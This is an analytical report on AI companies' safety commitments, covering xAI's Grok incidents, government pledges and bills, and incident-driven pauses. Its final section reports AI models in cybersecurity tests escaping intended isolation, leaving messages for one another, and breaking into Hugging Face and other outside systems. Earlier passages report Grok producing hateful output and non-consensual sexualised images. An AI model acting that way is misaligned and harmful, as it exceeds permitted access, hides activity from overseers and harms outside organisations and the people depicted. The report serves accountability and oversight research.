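xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework on 10 February 2025. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI said it would release an updated version within three months. May came and went without one, as Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, reported, so the company, which had already missed the deadline it accepted at Seoul for a finished framework, had now missed its own.

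On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. The next day it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July and blamed an update containing "deprecated code", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that an outdated instruction had got into the system prompt and led Grok to copy the tone of the posts around it, even extremist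 ones. If that account is right, the failure was in the system prompt, which the May promise was meant to protect, and the review either didn't cover this change or missed the problem.

xAI (2025) published its final framework on 20 August, 43 days after the posts. The dates suggest a reaction, but there are several rival triggers. The document had been overdue since May. xAI had released Grok 4, its newest model, on 9 July, and Fortune (2025) covered the criticism of its missing safety report on 17 July. At the end of July the company had also agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice. The framework doesn't mention the July posts, so the link is "timing only".

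xAI's framework did not address what had gone wrong in July, when Grok praised Hitler in public. It covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons and loss of control over AI systems, but has no rule on hateful output. It lists system prompts among xAI's safeguards but does not specify who may change them or who checks the changes. It also states, six weeks after the incident, that xAI's models "do not exhibit high levels of concerning propensities" in real-world settings. The response was unspecific on the scale that Allmendinger and colleagues use for company filings.

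In xAI's defence, safety frameworks are meant for catastrophes, and a rude or bigoted chatbot is not one. But xAI's framework relies partly on system prompts to make Grok refuse dangerous requests. The company had publicly lost control of Grok's system prompts twice, so it had good reason to explain how it would protect them.

The final August version was firmer than the draft because it set two actual thresholds, while the draft gave only examples of possible ones. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. But the final version also weakened the draft by making some duties optional. For example, it changed "would" to "may" in xAI's commitment to temporarily shut down a system if its continued operation made a catastrophe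 materially more likely.

The numbers were not demanding. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass the honesty test. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe, and that the framework reduced risk very little. xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the version dated 30 June 2026, which says xAI will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Outsiders no longer have a figure to check that judgement against.

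### The sexualised images of January 2026

Grok's other scandal involved a fault that had been public for months. Wiggers mentioned in May 2025 that a recent report had found Grok would undress women in photos on request. That summer xAI added an image generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content. On 28 December, Grok posted an image of two girls in sexualised clothing, and it later estimated their ages at 12 to 16. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported on 2 January that the company had said nothing for days. Grok had generated the widely quoted apology at a user's request.

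Two days after that image appeared, xAI (2025) issued a new version of its safety framework, dated 30 December. The timing was a coincidence. xAI says in it that the framework complies with California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January, and the document contains nothing about sexualised images.

xAI's actual response began in January, when it limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Newser's *X Limits Grok After Backlash Over Deepfakes* reports that California's attorney general announced another on 14 January and that X acted hours later. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. DW quotes a second promise from the same statement, to block users from generating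 such images where they are illegal.

Nine journalists soon tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They asked Grok to edit clothed photographs of themselves and their colleagues to show them in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the subject had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January (82%) and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January (67%). The drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every time, which shows that a working control was technically possible.

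The reporters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing images in the same numbers. The restriction therefore did much of what xAI had said about public posts, but users could still make similar pictures in the chatbot itself. Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that think-tank researchers found users still making explicit images in mid-January.

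The restrictions have since tightened. In October 2026 Ofcom disclosed new limits on Grok and said X had fixed a gap in its age checks, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had still not decided whether X broke the law. The European Commission has been investigating X since 26 January, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children from the episode and asks whether Europe needed a new rule or better enforcement of its existing ones.

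### Which harms get a fix

There is a good case that liability leads companies to make safety commitments. Character.AI and OpenAI each announced safety measures on the day a family sued, and outsiders could test the results without the companies' help. Fowler needed a spare account, and Reuters needed 98 prompts. The early fixes were often poor, but the next plaintiff or regulator could cite their failures. Character.AI went from pop-up warnings to a separate model and then to a ban in just over a year.

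Companies announced controls soon after the lawsuits, but months after the deaths. Setzer died nearly eight months before his mother's suit became public, and Raine died four and a half months before his family's did.

Liability also depends on someone being able and willing to sue. American law rarely lets members of a large group sue over insults to the group, so Grok's antisemitic posts in July brought xAI little risk of damages. xAI apologized and fixed the problem, but the framework it published six weeks later did not reflect the incident. Bad publicity alone can sometimes prompt a commitment, as it did after Grok's South Africa posts in May, but the review xAI promised evidently failed to prevent the July posts. Even identifiable victims may not be enough to make a company act. Women could have complained about Grok's undressing feature from at least May 2025, but X restricted it eight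 months later, when two regulators were already investigating.

Lawsuits are least effective against catastrophic risks, because nobody can sue over a biological attack that hasn't happened, and the damages from one could exceed everything the developer owns. Safety frameworks are supposed to cover those risks. But the harm from Grok's image tool was too small for xAI's framework, and for months nobody with enough power to force a change took it up.

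### Record table

The table omits xAI's draft framework of February 2025, which followed a pledge to governments.

| Trigger and date | Commitment and date | Lag | Link grade | What was promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia suit, public by 23 October 2024 | Character.AI's first measures, same day | 0 days | Named | Self-harm warnings; less sexual content for minors | Overtaken by stricter measures |
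| Texas families' suit, 9 December 2024 | Character.AI's teen measures, 12 December 2024 | 3 days | Attributed | A separate model for teenagers; parental controls | Overtaken by the 2025 ban |
| Garcia suit, 23 October 2024; Senate bill, 28 October 2025 | Character.AI's ban, 29 October 2025 | 371 days; 1 day | Attributed; timing only | No open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025 | No known loosening; no published outside test |
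| Raine suit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's promise of parental controls, 26 August 2025 | 0 days | Attributed | Controls for parents of teenage users | Launched 29 September 2025; a columnist bypassed them within days |
| Raine suit, 26 August 2025; federal inquiry, 11 September | OpenAI's age-prediction plan, 16 September 2025 | 21 days; 5 days | Attributed | A teenagers' version for anyone not clearly an adult | Wide rollout began in January 2026 |
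| Grok's South Africa posts, 14 May 2025 | xAI's system prompt rules, 15 May 2025 | 1 day | Named | Published prompts; review of changes; constant monitoring | Did not prevent the July 2025 posts |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 8 July 2025 | xAI's final framework, 20 August 2025 | 43 days | Timing only | Limits on dangerous answers and on lying | Both numbers gone since June 2026 |
| Grok's image of two girls, 28 December 2025 | X's image restrictions, 14 January 2026 | 17 days | Attributed | No editing of real people into revealing clothing by the Grok account | Tightened; British and EU investigations unfinished |

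## Pending laws and government requests

Lawsuits do little about catastrophic risks, so the pressure on AI companies to address those risks has come mainly from governments. This pressure takes the form of bills that may pass, requests from governments that could legislate instead, and public deadlines. Each should produce a different pattern in the dates of companies' safety commitments.

Companies have the most reason to respond to a bill while legislators can still change it. Letters, proposed amendments and voluntary alternatives should therefore be most common before the votes and the final signature, on dates that differ between companies. They should become less common once the bill passes or fails.

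When a government requests commitments, officials choose the day and the companies sign together, so the lag mostly measures how long the negotiation took. Because every company has to accept the same text, the promises will probably be modest and close to what the least willing company already does.

When governments set a deadline for companies to publish safety commitments, each company writes at its own pace and most will publish at the last moment. The time between the day the deadline was set and the day a company publishes will therefore be long and won't mean much. The number of days between publication and the deadline is more informative.

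Governments collected 37 company signatures on four days between July 2023 and September 2026 (7, 8, 16 and 6). The table below has one row for each joint signing.

### The pledges of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, but no leading laboratory did. On 4 May the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met Vice President Kamala Harris. On 16 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

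The White House announced voluntary pledges by seven AI companies on 21 July, 78 days after the meeting with Harris. Amazon, Inflection and Meta signed along with the four companies that had met her. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed on 12 September.

The companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and to guard the files containing their trained models. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, and to publish reports on what each major new model could do. But where a pledge mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the company's best at the time, so products already on sale were largely exempt.

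In the text published by the White House, the companies say they intend the pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text doesn't specify which government's regulations, so a company could argue that California's SB 53 or the European Union's rules have already ended part of its pledge.

That clause fits two opposite accounts of why the companies signed. They may have wanted a law and offered the pledges as an interim measure, or they may have offered them as a substitute that would make a law seem less urgent. That summer, Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* said the pledges might guide future rules or might "perhaps forestall regulation" by making Congress less inclined to hurry. Congress was still gathering information and was not close to passing a national AI law.

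One of the companies' pledges was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. Five days later, on 26 July, the four that had met Harris announced the Frontier Model Forum. Competitors could hardly design a joint organisation in five days, so they had probably been planning it while they negotiated the pledge. If so, the pledge required no extra work from them.

Sixteen months later, the trade publication MLex asked the original signatories about their progress. *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players* (Miller, 2024) reports that all except Inflection gave details and described the forum as one of their first steps. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, said the companies had kept their promise to publish test results with major new systems. Miller noticed that none of the updates, which the companies wrote about themselves, contained the word "audit".

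### The request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Britain's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so by 27 October, five days before the summit opened.

The threat of regulation behind this request was weak. The day before the policies appeared, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said in a speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, so fear of a British law can't explain much of the response. The companies had little reason to refuse, since they only had to write a few pages and a refusal would have been conspicuous at a summit their executives were about to attend.

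The companies mostly published descriptions of their existing practices. Anthropic could point to the Responsible Scaling Policy it had released on 19 September. OpenAI described a policy it was still developing, which it published as the Preparedness Framework on 18 December, more than six weeks after the summit. A month's notice gives a company enough time to describe its rules but not to write good new ones.

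At the summit itself, leading developers also agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI told MLex that they had worked with the British and American AI safety institutes before launching their newest models. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example.

### The Seoul deadline

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the governments of Britain and South Korea obtained a more specific promise. Sixteen companies each agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below them.

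That pause clause sounds much stricter than one would expect 16 companies to accept, but each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and could revise its approach later if it explained why. A reluctant company could therefore agree to the clause and deal with its consequences when it wrote its framework.

Publication dates bunched tightly before the deadline.

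| When the company first published a framework | Original Seoul signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| Between Seoul and the end of January 2025 | Naver | 1 |
| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft only) | 6 |
| Not among the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 6 |

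Google published its first framework, one of the three early ones, on 17 May 2024. This was four days before the Seoul summit, so the summit may explain the timing of this framework too.

Seven companies published frameworks between the Seoul summit and the opening of the Paris summit, six of them in the last eight days, which were 3% of the period. If the seven had picked dates at random, the expected number in those eight days would have been 0.2. The deadline clearly determined when these companies published, and for several it may be why they wrote a framework at all.

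Meta's framework came 258 days after the Seoul summit and Amazon's came after 265, so a search of only the month before each framework would have missed the summit that prompted it.

By this count, ten of the 16 signatories met the deadline, including xAI, which had only a draft. The penalty for missing it was bad publicity, and the six without a framework got little of that. Most of the six were some way behind the leading developers, so their absence mattered less than a reader might assume from the count.

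### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is a good test of how companies behave while a bill is pending, because it passed the California legislature and failed only when the governor vetoed it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

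The companies responded mainly by arguing about the bill. In July Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill only with changes. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster or when one was imminent, and otherwise to let them design their own precautions. In mid-August legislators adopted several of its proposals and dropped a plan for a new regulator. On 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI wrote the same day to oppose the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk, whose xAI the bill would have covered, supported it.

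Wiener replied to OpenAI that his bill would only require large laboratories to do what they had already promised, and the Seoul commitments supported his claim. Here, as later with SB 53, voluntary promises helped the case for a law instead of preempting it.

One voluntary offer in those weeks may have been a response to the bill. California's Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August. The next day OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their models before and after release. Altman welcomed OpenAI's agreement in a post that stressed the importance of doing this "at the national level", the same argument OpenAI made against the bill.

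That post suggests a connection, but the agreement must have predated the vote, because Altman had said about four weeks earlier that OpenAI was working with the institute on early access to its next model. Anthropic, which signed the same day, had just given the bill lukewarm approval. The link is therefore still rated "timing only", though OpenAI certainly used the coincidence.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. Within five months, six of the Seoul signatories published their first frameworks because they still faced the Paris deadline. The veto is therefore a poor test of whether companies had been making commitments only to stop the bill.

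OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, 198 days after the veto. By then President Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and competition had intensified, so nobody can isolate the effect of the bill's failure.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that shows companies one way to meet those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

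Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, and the Commission focuses on checking whether they do. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can take a company's adherence to the code into account when it sets the amount.

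By 1 August 2025, 22 days after publication, more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Meta had refused on 18 July. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Mistral and IBM, which published none of the twelve frameworks of the Seoul period, signed the European code within three weeks. Signing takes less work than writing a framework, and the safety chapter applies only to companies with very capable models. Even so, the contrast suggests that some companies will act for a legal advantage but not to meet a diplomatic deadline. The code is also a poor example of preemption, since the law already existed and companies signed to make complying with it easier.

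Meta's refusal suggests that signing imposed a burden, since Meta would otherwise have had little reason to accept the bad press. Meta still has to obey the Act, but by not signing it gave up the easier way to comply and kept its freedom to argue about what the law requires.

### The secret framework of 2026

President Trump abandoned the plan for reviewing new models in May 2026, then revived it within two weeks by signing an executive order on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the order a scaled-back version of the May draft, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

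The order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The voluntary review can last 30 days. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency runs the tests and that the benchmarks are classified. The order disclaims any power to license models or require approval before release, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

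The agencies met their deadline, but the public has not seen the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had read it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished more than a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

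Twenty-eight organisations, from the progressive Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. In a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), they accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons, but warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could help entrench them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same complaint and noted that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

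Secrecy also keeps the framework out of the record of commitments. A company may have promised the government a great deal under the framework and may be keeping every promise, but critics and rival companies can't check.

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies and Trump signed a one-page *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* after a lunch at the White House. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

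The accord has four points, which The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* sets out. A company should:

1. have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls and monitoring work as intended;
2. give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving reports from the auditors and from the staff who run the controls;
3. monitor its models in training and in use for dangerous abilities and unintended goals, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
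4. have an internal team check that all of this is working.

The third point describes what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, so it is incident-specific on Allmendinger and colleagues' scale. Reporters also linked the meeting to the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face case.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", which in practice means that a company that ignores it breaks no law and pays no fine. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and describes the accord as a stopgap while Trump opposes legislation and Congress is deadlocked. When Trump named the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading claims by companies. He also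 said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

The promise might still create some legal risk if a court accepts the theory behind California's November suit against OpenAI. But a vague promise is a weak basis for such a case, and none of the four points, as reported, contains a date or a number.

At least two signatories had to do little to meet the accord's terms. Seventeen days earlier, Anthropic had promised outside evaluators lasting access, and OpenAI had had a board committee with power over releases since September 2024. The others may have had more to do. Zuckerberg told reporters the agreement was "a start". It improves on 2023 in one way, because its text includes outside auditing, which the companies' updates to MLex did not mention.

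Preemption explains the timing less well than it seems to. President Trump, who asked for the accord, didn't want a federal law, so the companies didn't need a pledge to dissuade him from one. They had more to fear from Congress and the states. Trump had his own reasons to want a ceremony, since midterm elections were five weeks away and voters were angry about data centres. A government that can't or won't legislate may want a voluntary pledge as much as the companies do, because it lets both appear to have acted.

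### The antitrust suit

One lawsuit that month discouraged joint commitments. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had published his essay on pacing six days earlier.

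American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Customers who sue must prove such an agreement, and executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily made one. Their case looks difficult unless private messages reveal an agreement. The lawsuit may still have an effect before any ruling, because lawyers will tell executives to avoid meetings where companies would negotiate a slowdown.

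The companies disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors hold safety talks, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right, because companies can share test methods with little legal risk, as they have done in the Frontier Model Forum since 2023, while an agreement on how fast to train models is much closer to what the law prohibits. Most of the antitrust experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

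The White House accord, signed 11 days after the suit, makes "every company" responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and doesn't address the speed of development. That wording is consistent with caution about antitrust law, although only the dates connect it to the suit. Companies would have had good reason for caution, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal encouragement from officials does not make an illegal agreement legal.

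### Two bills and their sponsors

While Trump preferred self-policing, some members of Congress wanted a law. On 23 July 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill came from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026), and a draft had circulated in June, so it wasn't prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

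*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 10 September that OpenAI wanted the rules to include independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations a model must pass before release. Five days later, 54 days after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, a spokesperson said the company supported a key provision of the bill that requires independent evaluators, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). A company that backs one provision can still oppose the rest, and supporting a law is not a commitment, because the company hasn't promised to do anything if the law fails.

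On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the Commerce Department first persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators, whom the laboratories could pay, would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

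Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they would probably compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, but Anthropic's would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. It would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape control and automated AI research.

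Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had been arguing for these ideas for months and that lawmakers had asked to see them as legislative text. He accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the damage thresholds, but wrote that the power to stop a model needed safeguards against abuse. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and rejects most of it. He argues that officials should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

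The June export-control order had given Anthropic a particular reason to want courts to check the government's power over it. Anthropic's draft would have prevented much of what critics wanted a regulator to be able to do, and also some of what an unpredictable administration might do to a company it disliked. Anthropic could have written the same clauses to limit regulation or to protect itself from such an administration.

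### Heading off laws or asking for them

The companies say they have been asking for rules since 2023, and there is evidence for this. Altman proposed licensing before any serious bill existed. Amodei said in November 2024 that mandatory testing would be necessary within a year or so. A company that fears its rivals will cut corners has a sincere reason to want a law that binds them too.

David Evan Harris, who worked on responsible AI at Meta and later helped California legislators draft bills, told a Senate committee in 2024 that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth". He advised scepticism when AI executives ask for regulation, because he had seen the industry weaken or kill bills behind the scenes.

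How a company treats a specific bill is better evidence than its general statements, which it can make without giving anything up. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2026 endorsed one part of a federal bill that would override state laws. It can fairly claim to be consistent, because it has argued that national rules are better than state ones. That position was also convenient, because national rules were unlikely to pass for most of that time. Anthropic did more to accept a binding law in 2024, but it obtained substantial changes first, and in 2026 it circulated a federal draft weaker than the one already before Congress.

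The content of the voluntary commitments fits preemption better than their timing does. In 2023 and in the 2026 accord, companies promised little beyond what some of them already did, as firms would if they wanted to give up as little as possible. But any text that several rivals must sign will be similarly modest, whatever their motives. The July 2023 pledges, the Bletchley policies and the 2026 accord all came when the government that asked for them was not about to legislate. This timing is consistent with Maxwell and colleagues' model, because a modest promise works best early, but also with the simpler explanation that companies rarely refuse an easy request from a head of government.

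Most plausibly, the leading companies want regulation that is national, predictable and close to their existing practice, and have used voluntary commitments to show what it could look like. That would explain why their pledges so often ended up in bills, which a strategy of simply avoiding regulation would not. It would also explain why they so often opposed those bills or tried to soften them when legislators added enforcement.

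### Record table

The table omits the framework under the June 2026 order because that framework is secret. It also omits the companies' positions on bills because those positions are not commitments. For frameworks written to a deadline, the lag starts on the day governments announced the deadline.

| Trigger and date | Commitment and date | Lag | Link grade | What was promised | Status in December 2026 |
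|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris's meeting with four chief executives, 4 May 2023 | White House pledges by seven companies, 21 July 2023 | 78 days | Attributed | Testing, security, labelling and public reports for new models | No fixed end date; meant to last until regulation replaces them |
| First round of pledges, 21 July 2023 | Same pledges by eight more companies, 12 September 2023 | 53 days | Attributed | As above | As above |
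| White House pledges, 21 July 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, 26 July 2023 | 5 days | Attributed | Shared safety standards and research | Operating as a nonprofit |
| British government's request, September 2023 | Safety policies published before Bletchley, by 27 October 2023 | About a month | Named | Descriptions of each company's safety practices | Overtaken by safety frameworks |
| Seoul summit, 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments by 16 companies, same day | 0 days | Named | A framework by the Paris summit; no model whose risks exceed its thresholds | Ten met the deadline, one with a draft |
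| Paris deadline, set on 21 May 2024 | Six first frameworks, 3 to 10 February 2025 | 258 to 265 days | Attributed | Danger thresholds and safeguards | xAI's draft replaced in August 2025; companies have revised others |
| California Assembly's vote on SB 1047, 28 August 2024 | OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing agreements, 29 August 2024 | 1 day | Timing only | Federal testing before and after release | Testing continued after the government renamed the institute in 2025 |
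| EU code of practice, 10 July 2025 | Signatures by most leading developers, by 1 August 2025 | Up to 22 days | Named | To follow the code as a way of complying with the AI Act | In force; Meta never joined the first signatories |
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, 21 July 2026 | White House accord by six companies, 29 September 2026 | 70 days | Attributed | Outside audits, board oversight, monitoring and internal checks | No enforcement mechanism announced at signing |

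## AI systems that broke out of tests, and the pauses that followed

In the September accord, six companies promised to keep their models from hacking outside systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had already spent two months changing how they trained and tested models, because some of their own models had hacked outside systems.

Outsiders seldom learn how long a company knew about a laboratory incident before disclosing it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published timelines of their incidents, so readers can compare when the companies learned of them with when they disclosed them.

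### The break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to cut them off from the internet. The models still reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them in its first disclosure as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. A research model that the company never meant to release carried out most of the attack.

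OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warnings to late May, when an internal team saw signs that models in training were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July the security team opened an incident because the models' activity had knocked out an internal service. The leaders of that response didn't grasp the messages' significance, and testing resumed after repairs. The break-in at Hugging Face began within days. OpenAI discovered it through an alert on 19 July and told the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after the first warnings.

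OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left them connected.

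Anthropic published these findings on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Without OpenAI's accident, the incidents might never have been found.

In August a fourth incident, from January, turned up in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had acted recklessly. It attributed the earlier mistake partly to wanting to disclose quickly.

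Other companies and testers reported incidents too. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access. According to Rep. Lieu's office, Meta disclosed that week that one of its models had hacked an outside system.

### From emergency limits to a new framework

OpenAI first halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. By 28 July it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind the break-in. On 5 August its staff spoke at a security conference, and Axios quotes one of them as saying the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

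Two days later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and that it was pausing work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

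On 18 August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold on 26 August. The company also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect what future models could do, but it gave no date for the new version.

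Besides the 30-minute target for alerts, OpenAI published an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. Keeping the promise therefore takes a lot of computing power, but OpenAI did not promise to maintain that percentage. If it fell to 10%, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had built more efficient monitors or had started watching less closely.

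### An accident and a threshold

The break-in was an accident, but OpenAI had written down the Critical threshold in 2023, before any model could reach it. A threshold lets a company act before anyone is hurt and before it is certain of the danger. OpenAI restricted Astra 25 days before formally rating it Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

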